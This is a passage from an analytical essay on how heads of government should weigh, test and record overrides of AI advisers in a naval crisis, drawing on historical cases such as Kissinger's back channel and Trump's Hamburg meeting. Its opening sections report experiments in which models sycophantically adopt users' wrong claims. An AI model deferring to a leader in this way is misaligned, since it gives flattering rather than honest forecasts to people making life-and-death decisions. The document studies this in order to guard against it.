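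The model also predicts that the distortion matters most when what people want differs from what they believe. A prime minister who wants to launch but doubts the ally would therefore be at greater risk than one who wants to launch and trusts him. This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers. Egorov and Sonin derive it from assumptions about the AI's objectives that real AI systems may not satisfy.

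Experiments confirm that models follow their users' mistakes, some much more often than others. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

Shapira and colleagues found an even wider range among newer models. In a test where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. When the prompt described the source of the same suggestions as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of them and Opus 5 27%. Opus 5 also changed its answer less often when the suggestion was right. An adviser like Opus 5 might resist a leader's wishful thinking but also ignore a genuine promise.

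Shapira and colleagues also doubt that models agree with users mainly to win their approval. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases. They suggest that models treat any claim in the prompt as evidence and rely too heavily on the user's claims. In open-source models, they found a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy. Setting these to zero made the models less sycophantic but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

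This is hard to reconcile with Egorov and Sonin's assumption that an AI slants its advice to please its user. But Shapira and colleagues told the models that only factual correctness counted, and they used exam-style questions with settled answers. A model may behave differently when a president asks whether his war will succeed.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, studied questions closer to a leader's, because they involve real uncertainty. One task was to predict how a negotiation or another conversation would end. They asked models for a probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. Any further shift in the answer from the second version to the third measures deference to the user, as distinct from reasonable use of an opinion as evidence. They found clear signs of this deference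 across several models. It usually increased errors in models that already overreacted to evidence, but in models that underreacted, it could accidentally bring the answer closer to the right one.

### Checks on the adviser's answer

The simplest check is for an aide to enter the promise without saying that the leader heard it. Atwell and colleagues' comparison supports this, as does Shapira and colleagues' finding that models follow an unsupported claim more often when it comes from a user than from a neutral third party. But nobody has tested the check with heads of government. The aide must also describe the source plainly, since "a senior official with excellent access" could influence the adviser more than the leader's name would.

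Suppose the adviser's estimate is 40% when it isn't told about the promise, 58% when "a participant in the call" reports it, and 70% when the prime minister does. The 12-point difference between the last two estimates probably comes from deference to the prime minister, provided both versions say that the person heard the words directly.

The staff can also test the reverse claim by telling a fresh copy of the adviser that the ally has privately refused. The estimate needn't fall by the same amount that the promise raised it, because a private refusal may be much stronger evidence than a private promise. The adviser's explanations are more revealing than the size of the change. If it cites the ally's coming election as a reason he will keep a promise in one run and as a reason he will refuse in the other, the election isn't really supporting either conclusion. Researchers already use reversals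 as a control. Shapira and colleagues had the user and an outside source support different wrong answers, then ran each pair again with the answers swapped. But using a reversal to protect a leader from her adviser's agreement is still only a proposal.

Egorov and Sonin also suggest varying what the user wants separately from what she believes. The aide could describe one prime minister who hopes to launch and another who hopes to avoid it, giving both the same evidence and the same expectations about the ally. The AI's estimate of the probability that the bases will open should be the same for both. Egorov and Sonin show in their model that such comparisons can reveal how far the AI's advice responds to the facts, but the result is theoretical.

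The staff can check the adviser's arithmetic using only one version of the promise. Before the adviser revises its forecast, they ask it how often willing and unwilling allies would make a promise like this one. If it answers 90% for willing allies and 60% for unwilling ones, Bayes' rule raises its forecast from 40% to 50%. If it then announces 67%, that is 17 points higher than its own figures imply, and the staff should ask why. Atwell and colleagues use this kind of comparison to measure how far models depart from Bayesian reasoning. They also found that correcting the models' probabilities afterwards, or training models to be consistent, significantly reduced the errors. A consistent adviser can still be wrong if it has estimated the rates badly.

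Telling the adviser not to flatter the leader is easier than any of this. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the newest models). Staff who use such an instruction should test it on old cases with known outcomes, including some in which a private promise turned out to be true.

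Finally, the adviser should have to say what would show that the promise was false. It might say, for example, that an ally who meant to open his port on the 10th would have told the harbour master by the 5th and moved his own frigates off the main quay. Nobody appears to have tested whether this request reduces sycophancy, and a model can produce a plausible list of warning signs and still agree with everything the leader said. The list is still useful if her staff can check it against evidence that doesn't depend on her hopes, such as a satellite photograph of the quay on the 6th.

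## What to do when the knowledge must stay secret

Suppose the ally's prime minister ended the call by asking the leader to tell nobody about his promise. She then can't tell the AI adviser what he said or ask her staff to test the promise. If she weighs it alone, nobody will point out that the wording was vague or that the ally had a reason to humour her. She can still get some help without breaking his confidence, though most ways of getting it reveal more than they seem to.

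### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

A good reason for keeping a fact from an adviser is usually a fear that particular people will find out. The staff can ask about those people without asking for the fact.

| Reason for secrecy | Who must not find out | What the staff can ask her |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise of confidence** | Anyone the ally did not agree to | Did he mean to exclude your own officials, and could you ask him to make an exception? |
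| **Danger to a source** | The rival | Could someone identify the source from the fact alone? |
| **Deniability** | The ally's voters, or the rival | What would the ally say if a reporter asked him about it tomorrow? |
| **Leaks** | The press | Who can read what you type into the adviser? |
| **Later publication** | Legislators, courts and historians | Does the law require a record anyway? |
| **Distrust of the supplier** | The company that built the adviser, and its home government | Can the adviser run on machines the company can't reach? |

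Leaders can reasonably fear that their private conversations will later be published. In March 1971 Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, joked to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that he would like to read Dobrynin's reports on him after they had both left government. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that he never expected to see the Soviet archives in his lifetime. The two governments jointly published their records of the conversations in 2007. The request from two House Democrats to preserve Trump's exchanges with Grok suggests that conversations with a chatbot could become public much sooner.

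A leader can also use any of these reasons for secrecy to protect a weak claim, because nobody can check what they can't see. Secrecy alone doesn't show whether her claim is weak, since a leader with a real promise and one with a vague impression would both refuse to discuss it. But if her reason is good, there is usually someone she can tell. If she fears the press, she can tell one discreet official, and if she distrusts the supplier, she can tell any official with the right clearance. If she finds a new objection to each person the staff suggest, they should give her claim very little weight.

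### What Kissinger's advisers didn't know

Kissinger opened his confidential channel with Dobrynin in February 1969, according to a summary of the joint records that the State Department (2007) published. He used it partly to bypass his own colleagues. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) describes how the two men kept information from the secretary of state, William Rogers. Kissinger told Dobrynin what to tell Rogers and what to withhold, so on some questions the Soviet ambassador knew more about American policy than the secretary of state did.

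Dobrynin's access didn't always make him a good forecaster. In the spring of 1972 he thought Nixon wanted a successful summit too much to approve major military action against North Vietnam, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. But Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before the summit.

By the autumn of 1973 Kissinger was also secretary of state. The historian Kipnis (2023) writes that nearly all the relevant information about the Middle East was on Kissinger's desk, and at times only in his head. On 6 October the CIA reported that neither side seemed intent on starting a war, and later that day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

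The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) lists information that Kissinger had not shared with the agency's director, William Colby, including talks with Dobrynin, private messages from Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, and warnings from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the Arabs were serious about war. On 30 September, worried by Syrian tanks massing near the Golan Heights, Kissinger asked the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau for quick assessments. Both, unaware of Brezhnev's warnings, thought an attack unlikely.

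If a leader withholds a fact from her AI adviser and then asks for a new forecast, the forecast will stay much the same. She may take that as a sign that the fact matters less than she thought, although the adviser never considered it.

Still, secrecy was probably not the main cause of the failure in 1973. Three weeks after the attack, in the CIA's *Critique of Middle East Crisis* (1973), Colby told Kissinger that the way analysts interpreted the facts had been more of a problem than a lack of facts. Their assumptions had kept them from accepting fairly good evidence of a coming war. They relied heavily on Israeli intelligence, and Sadat had threatened war several times without starting one. Having explained away the tanks, they could also have dismissed Brezhnev's warnings as an attempt to make Washington put pressure on Israel.

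Kissinger had those warnings, and the attack still surprised him. Nixon had also predicted early in 1973 that war was coming, but Quandt (2023), who worked on the Middle East for the National Security Council at the time, writes that his collapsing political position then distracted him. Some officials outside the secret channel had seen the danger, including Ray Cline, head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, who told Rogers that spring that renewed fighting would be "a better than even bet" by autumn. The secret messages would have given the CIA's analysts a reason to question their assumptions, but perhaps not a strong enough one.

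Colby complained that the back channel was becoming the main channel, which wasted the efforts of people outside it. But he argued that analysts who didn't have all the information could still be useful, because their independent view might alert Kissinger to a mistake. An AI adviser that hasn't heard about the promise can help a leader in the same way. It doesn't know about the call, so its 40% estimate can't reflect her enthusiasm for it.

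### Advisers who find out anyway

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, got around Kissinger's secrecy through Charles Radford, a navy clerk who joined their liaison office at the National Security Council in September 1970. He soon began copying White House papers for the admirals who ran the office, and they passed the copies to the Joint Chiefs. According to *164. Editorial Note*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Radford went through Kissinger's briefcase during a trip and sometimes kept carbon copies that staff had meant to burn.

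The copying came to light in December 1971, when investigators looking for the source of newspaper leaks gave Radford a lie-detector test. *New Evidence Confirms Pentagon Stole and Leaked Top Secret Documents* reproduces the tape on which an aide, John Ehrlichman, told Nixon that the copying had gone on for about 13 months. Radford even knew about Kissinger's secret talks with the North Vietnamese. Nixon closed the liaison office but prosecuted nobody, because he didn't want a public fight with the Joint Chiefs. The affair is named after Radford and the Joint Chiefs' chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer.

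*New Evidence* blames the affair on the Pentagon's exclusion from decisions about Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. That is a plausible motive, though the Joint Chiefs might have wanted to read Kissinger's papers even if he had consulted them more. Kissinger had misjudged who knew his secrets. He and his deputy, Alexander Haig, had been sending confidential messages through Moorer's own communications and now feared that those were compromised too.

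Even an honest AI adviser might find the promise by accident if it can search the leader's email or the notes of her calls. It would then raise its estimate, and she would count the promise twice by raising the estimate again. Before the staff assume a forecast doesn't account for the promise, they need to know which files the adviser can read.

### The Hamburg notes

Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Hamburg in July 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump has concealed details of his face-to-face encounters with Putin* (2019), reprinted from The Washington Post, reports that Trump took his interpreter's notes and told the interpreter not to discuss the meeting with other officials. When two officials asked for more detail, the interpreter would confirm only that Putin had denied interfering in the 2016 election and that Trump had replied, "I believe you."

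American officials, most of them unnamed, said that no detailed record of Trump's face-to-face meetings with Putin existed, even in classified files. At times they had to rely on intelligence reports about how the Kremlin had reacted. The White House disputed their account, saying that the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, who had attended the Hamburg meeting, fully briefed other officials straight afterwards.

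Trump also had reason to worry about leaks, since embarrassing details of his early conversations with foreign leaders had reached the press. When an interviewer raised this in KUER's *'Washington Post' Journalist Reports Trump Hid Details Of Meetings With Putin* (2019), Greg Miller, who wrote the Post's report, replied that Trump's precautions suggested there were things he didn't want even his own staff to hear.

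The precautions couldn't keep the talks secret from Moscow. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Russians know exactly what Putin and Trump talked about* (2019), the historian Svetlana Savranskaya says she assumes that Putin's interpreters follow the Soviet tradition of keeping detailed notes. If so, Russia may have a much fuller record of the talks than the United States. The leader in the naval case would have the same problem if she kept no note of her call. If the ally later claimed he had promised only emergency repairs, she would have just her memory to set against his transcript.

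### The case for secret channels

Some agreements probably needed secrecy. *Nixon's Back Channel to Moscow* argues that private channels let the American and Soviet governments agree to disagree and prepared the way for the Moscow summit of May 1972, where they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear weapons. It also concedes that the channels were a weak foundation for lasting good relations. Kissinger made his first trip to Beijing in secret in July 1971, seven months before Nixon's visit. If Nixon had announced Kissinger's trip beforehand, Taiwan's supporters in Congress would have had time to organise against it, and a failure would have embarrassed the American and Chinese governments.

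Perhaps the strongest example is the Cuban missile crisis, which John F. Kennedy helped to end by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Publicly trading away an ally's defences under threat could have badly damaged NATO. Khrushchev accepted the promise even though Kennedy insisted on keeping it secret.

Nobody can know whether open talks would have failed in any of these cases. Even if they would have, these leaders still had advisers. Kennedy discussed the Turkish missiles with a small group before his brother took the offer to Dobrynin, and hid the offer from several other advisers. Kissinger had a staff and kept notes. Their successes support telling very few people, but they don't show that a leader gains anything by telling nobody.

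### Break-even figures published in advance

A leader discloses least if the adviser gives its break-even figures with every recommendation. The leader in the naval case can then compare her own estimate with the 60% break-even figure without mentioning the promise.

The adviser should give such figures routinely for every important assumption, including the weather, the rival's submarines and the vote in parliament. If her office asks only about the bases, the question suggests she has heard something about them.

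Her decision can also reveal the secret. Anyone who has seen the 40% and the 60% and then sees the fleet sail can guess that she has good news about the bases. A longer list of figures makes this harder to guess, because her news could be about the submarines instead.

This option also leaves her to judge the promise alone, and nobody will notice if she assumes that unwilling allies rarely make false promises. If she has two secrets, she can also go wrong by considering them separately. Suppose the operation also fails if the rival's submarines put to sea, and the 60% threshold assumes they won't. If she has privately learned that there is a 25% chance they will, she needs an 80% chance that the bases will open, because 80% of 75% is 60%. Someone who checked each figure separately could launch with a 65% chance of the bases opening, even though the expected result would be a loss.

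### A recommendation for each possible message

The leader can also ask the adviser for a separate recommendation for each thing the ally might have told her. This is more useful than a recommendation for each possible state of the world, such as open or closed bases, because she knows only what the ally said, not whether it is true. The table uses invented numbers to show what the adviser might produce for 100 crises like this one.

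| What the ally said in private | Bases open | Bases stay closed | Chance that they open | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise naming a port and a date | 18 | 9 | 67% | Launch |
| A warm but vague promise | 18 | 27 | 40% | Don't launch |
| No promise | 4 | 24 | 14% | Don't launch |

The bases open in 40 of the 100 crises, which matches the adviser's forecast. The adviser has weighed the evidence without learning which row is true. Officials who know nothing about the call can also dispute the numbers, for example if they think unwilling allies name dates more often. If unwilling allies named dates in 15 crises instead of 9, the chance in the first row would drop to 55% and the recommendation there would change.

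A reader of the table learns only that someone thought a private promise possible, which is to be expected when a government needs an ally's bases. But real promises seldom fit a row exactly. The ally may have named the port but not the date, or attached a condition. Covering every combination of five such details would take 32 rows. If the staff instead add one row with the exact port, date and conditions, a reader may guess that it describes a real call.

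The leader can also choose the wrong row. If she wants to launch, she may remember "early next month" as a date.

### One trusted official

If the leader tells one official about the promise, that official can choose the row instead. The official reads the note of the call, applies the tests for a private assurance and tells the adviser only how strong the evidence is, for example a likelihood ratio of about 2. This reveals the whole secret to the official, and the adviser still learns that favourable evidence exists and may well guess what kind.

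In 1973, Colby attended the crisis meetings and knew things that his analysts didn't, so he gave them requirements which, he told Kissinger, "I at least pretended to be my own". The analysts could then work on the right questions without learning why those questions mattered. Colby called this a reasonable compromise between secrecy and their wish to know more, though he admitted it didn't satisfy them.

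The arrangement fails if the official won't contradict the leader or won't report what he knows. Tillerson attended the Hamburg meeting, but according to the Post's sources, even the national security adviser never got a comprehensive account from him. It also fails if the official runs the secret channel himself, as Kissinger did, because he will be judging his own work. The leader should choose someone with no stake in the operation before the crisis, when she isn't yet looking for a particular answer. Adding a second official would improve the check but increase the risk of a leak.

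### A restricted copy that keeps no record

In the option that discloses the most, the leader describes the promise in full to a separate copy of the adviser, on a machine with no outside connection, and erases the conversation afterwards. This copy can rework the whole plan, as the ordinary adviser would if it knew about the promise.

A leader who consults an isolated copy of the AI adviser can't easily confirm that it keeps no record. Software often writes temporary files and backups, and whoever maintains the machine may be able to read them. The law may also forbid her to erase the conversation. The copy won't have this week's news unless someone loads it, and a technician asked to load everything about one foreign port will guess the subject.

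The new plan can reveal the ally's promise even if the machine is secure. If the fleet sails without its tankers, on a date that makes sense only if the port is open, the navy's planners can infer what the ally has agreed to. The leader may have to delay the parts of the plan that depend on the promise or give the planners another explanation for them.

### What governments had in place by 2026

American agencies already had isolated models of this general kind. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put GPT-4 for intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection, where the model could read files but not learn from them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security work and said agencies were already using them in classified settings.

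These agencies rely on AI infrastructure that they neither own nor could replicate, as Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. He traces part of the government's current policy to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms barring its model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. A leader could therefore lose access to a familiar adviser for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

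Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. They must also test their systems for confidentiality.

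The published text doesn't specify how long a system may keep what users enter, or who may read it, though a classified annex due by early September may do so. The supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a leader's adviser in a crisis, but a leader with a secret promise still needs separate rules on deletion and access. The memorandum also orders agencies to start exchanging data and models across separately secured networks. That should help analysts who work on the same problem, but a promise meant for one machine would need to stay out of the exchange. A classified network also doesn't keep out insiders like Radford, whose job gave him access to secret papers.

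Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took a different approach and built his own assistant, which The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) calls a diplomatic second brain. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), he says it runs on a small, cheap computer and uses an open-source program called NanoClaw. He talks to it through WhatsApp, and it searches a database of speeches, transcripts and other material he has chosen. He uses it to prepare for meetings and draft speeches, and finds it so useful that he hasn't dared to switch it off.

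For security, he enters only material that is already public. He said a hacker would get little more than his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. The rule protects private assurances by keeping them out of the system, so the assistant can't help him weigh them.

Hackers could also tamper with these systems as well as read them. A Bloomberg column republished by Investor.bg quotes Asha Hemrajani, a security researcher in Singapore, warning that such manipulation could cause strategic errors. Even a database of public speeches would be worth altering if a minister relied on it before a negotiation. The minister's questions could also reveal secrets. If he asked three times in one evening about an ally's law on foreign warships, anyone who saw the messages could guess what he had just discussed on the phone.

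## Recording an override and judging it afterwards

A leader who has followed the steps so far will seldom need to override her AI adviser. If she tells it about the ally's promise and its forecast rises past 60%, the adviser will recommend the naval operation too. An override is still justified if she can't tell the adviser what she knows, or if she has told it and found that it didn't take the fact into account. Her knowledge must also have passed its test and raise the chance of open bases above the break-even probability.

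That last condition is easy to abuse, because an adviser may take the promise into account and still disagree with her. If it raises its forecast only to 50% because the ally's parliament can close the port, it has weighed the promise, and she has no grounds to override it. But if it estimates that 90% of willing allies and 30% of unwilling ones would make such a promise, and still answers 50%, its own figures imply 67%, and she can reasonably act on the higher figure.

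In the rest of this example, the promise has to stay secret. One trusted official has read the note of the call and settled on the same rates, 90% and 30%. The chance that the bases will open is therefore 67%, launching is worth about 7 points on average, and the leader launches. There is still a one in three chance that the bases will stay closed, so the outcome wouldn't show whether she was right to override.

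### Authority and accuracy

An elected leader may feel that she owes nobody this much justification. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, argues that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong" about the use of force. He and the historian Richard Kohn explain the idea in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers. Civilians have the final say because voters choose them and can remove them, not because they are wiser than generals. In a 2022 open letter, *To Support and Defend*, eight former US defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that civilians may insist on a policy that turns out to be a mistake, even if others warned them, but must take responsibility for the consequences.

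The argument applies equally to an AI adviser, which is also unelected. Feaver and Kohn add that a leader's right to be wrong includes a right to hear workable options for the course she prefers, if only to see how difficult it would be. An adviser that recommends against launching should therefore still produce the best launch plan it can.

Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University thinks leaders should also question professional advice. His book *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister. According to the Claremont Review of Books, these men learned enough about war to ask their officers hard questions. They sometimes bullied, but they also promoted people who disagreed with them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word. He told the Harvard Crimson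 (2002) that it is "not about bullying or intimidation". The Hoover Institution's account of the book stresses that such questioning exposes the assumptions behind a plan. A prime minister could likewise ask her adviser what assumptions about the ally's parliament lie behind its 40% figure.

Both arguments concern who should decide, and a leader's right to decide doesn't make the ally more likely to open his bases. Cohen comes closer to addressing accuracy, since a good question can reveal a bad assumption. But he chose four leaders who won their wars, so his book can't show how often leaders who questioned their generals just as closely lost.

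### What to write down before the outcome

The leader should record her forecast before anyone knows what the ally will do, because people misremember their own predictions. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

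Her record for the naval case might look like this.

| Entry | What her office writes on 3 June |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | On 2 June the ally's prime minister promised by phone that our ships could refuel at his naval base from the 10th. |
| **Kind** | A fact the adviser lacks (a private assurance), not a different reading of shared evidence or a different goal |
| **Leader's probability** | 67%, from rates of 90% and 30% |
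| **Adviser's probability** | 40%, without knowledge of the promise |
| **Decision** | The adviser recommends against launching below 60%. The leader orders the fleet to sail on the 7th. |
| **Date and test** | If the fleet sails, one of our warships will have refuelled at the base by midnight on 12 June. |
| **Who may open it** | The leader and the official who read the note; the cabinet secretary from 13 June |

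Both probabilities must refer to the same event, so the staff should ask the adviser to forecast again using the exact test in the record.

Recording the kind of claim makes it harder for the leader to change her reasons later. If the port stays closed, she may be tempted to say that she launched mainly to show resolve. But showing resolve is a goal, and the record shows that she justified the launch with a factual claim.

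The staff should also keep the adviser's full recommendation so that they can judge the adviser as well. Feaver's *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses a similar suggestion by a colleague, Golby. In a debate about whether officers should resign over bad decisions, Golby thought it more useful to ask whether the officers had given candid expert advice beforehand.

### Scoring the two forecasts

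The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no event it is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast that proves completely wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (Brier's original version gives figures twice as large.)

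| | A warship refuels by the 12th | No warship refuels |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader (67%)** | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| **Adviser (40%)** | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The score rewards honesty. Suppose the leader believes 67% but writes 90% to look decisive. If 67% is accurate, her score will average 0.27, which is worse than the 0.22 she would average by writing 67%.

But the Brier score measures only the accuracy of the forecast, so it can't show whether the decision was good. If the true chance was 58%, her forecast of 67% was much closer than the adviser's 40%, but launching would still lose 2 points on average.

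The comparison also slightly favours the leader, because the adviser had no information about the promise. If her forecast scores better, that may only show that the promise was informative. To test her judgement, the staff can describe the promise to an isolated copy of the adviser before the outcome is known and score that forecast too. If the copy also forecasts 67%, she contributed a useful fact but showed no special skill in weighing it.

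### How little a few overrides prove

Suppose a leader overrides her adviser four times, each time because she expects an event it gave a 40% chance, and the event happens three times. Even if the adviser's 40% was correct every time and her knowledge added nothing, she would have about an 18% chance of being right in at least three of four cases, and about a 5.5% chance of being right in at least seven of ten. These figures assume the cases are independent. If all four involved the same ally, one good relationship might explain her whole record.

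A leader whose knowledge is valuable can still have a poor record. If each event she relies on has a two-in-three chance of happening, she has only a 56% chance of being right in at least seven of ten cases.

Her staff can weigh her record the way they weighed the promise. Exactly three successes in four are about 2.6 times as probable for a leader whose predicted events happen two-thirds of the time as for one whose predicted events happen 40% of the time. Suppose the staff initially give her a 10% chance of being the more accurate kind, roughly the share of bail judges who beat the algorithm. A record of three successes in four raises that chance to 22%, and a record of seven in ten raises it to 40%.

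Brier scores don't solve the problem. Suppose the leader always says 67%, the adviser always says 40%, and the true probability is 67%. The leader would need about 50 overrides before her expected lead in Brier score was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Few prime ministers make that many decisions about the use of force.

### Predictions along the way

The leader can collect evidence faster by predicting what the ally will do before the ships arrive. To protect the secret, her staff should ask the adviser to forecast these events as part of a longer list. The outcomes below are invented.

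| Prediction | Leader | Adviser | Did it happen? | Leader's score | Adviser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The port announces by the 5th that merchant ships must leave the main quay | 60% | 30% | No | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| The ally's frigates leave the quay by the 6th | 65% | 35% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| A warship refuels by the 12th | 67% | 40% | Yes | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Her average score is 0.20 and the adviser's is 0.29. The three predictions are not independent, but she still learns more from all three than from the last one alone, and some of it before the fleet sails.

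Suppose the staff think 75% of allies who will open their bases would make the port announcement by the 5th, as would 30% of those who won't. When no announcement comes, the leader should lower her estimate from 67% to 42% and plan to keep the ships at home. The next day the frigates leave. If 85% of willing allies and 25% of unwilling ones would move them by then, her estimate should rise to 71%, and the fleet can sail on the 7th as she ordered.

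Neither set of predictions can show what would have happened if she had followed the adviser. When she launches, she finds out whether the port opens, but not whether the rival would have backed down anyway. If she had kept the fleet at home, the ally might never have had to decide about his port. Decisions to hold back are therefore especially hard to judge, and a leader who cancels an operation can always say she avoided a disaster. Predictions about the ally's frigates help because they can be checked whether or not she later launches.

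### Testing whether people know something extra

With enough recorded predictions, a government could test whether its leaders or diplomats know anything the adviser doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test and tries it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals assess these patients with a standard risk score that combines nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. A doctor can also ask about things the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

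The doctors' predictions were not very accurate. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a risk score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care.

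To find out whether the doctors still knew something extra, Alur and colleagues matched pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. For each pair, a computer chose at random, with even odds, whether to swap the doctors' two decisions. It repeated this for all the pairs 1,000 times, counting the errors each time. If the doctors had relied only on the nine facts, the swapped decisions should have been about as accurate as the real ones.

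The swapped decisions were clearly less accurate than the doctors' actual ones. Among 1,000 matched pairs of patients, a swap would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. The doctors therefore had useful information, even though they were less accurate overall than a simple rule. A leader with a poor forecasting record may also know something worth telling the adviser, even if she shouldn't override it.

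The test needs many cases because so few pairs are informative. With 100 pairs of patients, the result was inconclusive (p = 0.061), but with 250 it was strong (p = 0.003). In simulations, the test needed about 1,200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right 60% of the time on questions where the algorithm's inputs were no help. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time on those questions for the test to have the same chance.

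No two crises are identical in everything an AI adviser has read, so the staff would have to match predictions that the AI rated as equally likely. Alur and colleagues tried something similar by matching patients with the same total risk score, and got much the same result. In another simulation, 40 pairs gave roughly an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right 70% of the time. One leader's overrides would never supply 40 pairs, but a foreign ministry whose ambassadors each recorded a few predictions a month might collect them within a year or two. The ministry would probably need more than 40, because every simulated pair contained one event that happened and one that didn't, and not every real pair would.

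The method also assumes that the staff can observe every outcome and that the forecasts don't affect what happens. A leader who predicts that an ally will open his port and then sends a fleet towards it breaks the second assumption. Ambassadors' predictions suit the method better, provided nobody acts on them.

### Rules that limit overrides

Retailers have tested restrictions on overrides in ways that a government can't. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a seller of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool in case they had information it lacked. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. However, the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones, possibly because the tool had less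 sales history for the newer products. If so, a leader's knowledge may be worth more when the adviser has few similar cases to learn from, such as when the ally's government is only a month old.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices, and managers who follow fashion trends can propose larger discounts. The first experiment covered 32,000 products and blocked some of the managers' changes that the company's model expected to do badly, and profits rose. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked every change. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. In that experiment, the changes the model expected to do well did increase profits.

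A ban on overrides would therefore have prevented the use of valuable knowledge as well as preventing mistakes. It would also have removed a safeguard against absurd errors. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions unsupervised algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny.

Zalando could screen overrides because its model estimated the profit margin at each price. A government has no such model for a naval operation. The break-even calculation is a rough substitute, since it depends on estimates by the leader's own staff. A cabinet could still agree that an override goes ahead at once if it rests on a checkable fact, but waits a day for a second official to examine it if it rests on an impression. The leader would still make the decision, so the rule needn't conflict with her right to be wrong.

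None of these experiments tested whether people override more wisely when they have to give reasons. The US probation officers justified their discretionary overrides in writing and got a supervisor's approval, but the overrides still made the predictions less accurate. At Zalando, a second group of managers had to approve the proposed discounts, but they reviewed them in batches that could contain thousands of products and checked only the overall discount. Approvers are unlikely to catch a bad override if they don't examine the reason for it.

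### Whether records do more harm than good

A leader may object that a written record will make her afraid to override even when she should. Feaver and Kohn warn that when a leader rejects her officers' single recommendation and the recommendation leaks, critics will use it against her. Voters may be receptive to that criticism. In a 2019 survey, Ron Krebs and two colleagues found that Americans were very deferential to the military's judgement about when to use force (Faculti, 2023). Nobody knows whether voters would defer to an AI adviser in the same way, but critics could easily attack a leader for ignoring one.

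The fear of exposure could change her decision. Suppose a failed launch would do 60 points of harm to the country, and exposure would add 30 points of harm to her personally. Her own break-even probability then rises from 60% to 69%, so at 67% she keeps the ships at home, although the country would have gained from launching.

Her office can reduce this distortion by keeping the same record when she follows the adviser. If she cancels on its advice and the ally then opens his port to another navy, the record will show that both she and the adviser were wrong. If the office records only her overrides, only they can embarrass her, and agreeing with the adviser becomes the safe choice. A record can also help her after an override fails, since it shows that she relied on a specific promise and put the chance of failure at one in three.

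Legislators and courts may also demand the record. *To Support and Defend* points out that Congress can compel officials to testify about military matters, with narrow exceptions such as executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice confidential. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected Nixon's claim of that privilege and ordered him to hand over tapes of his conversations.

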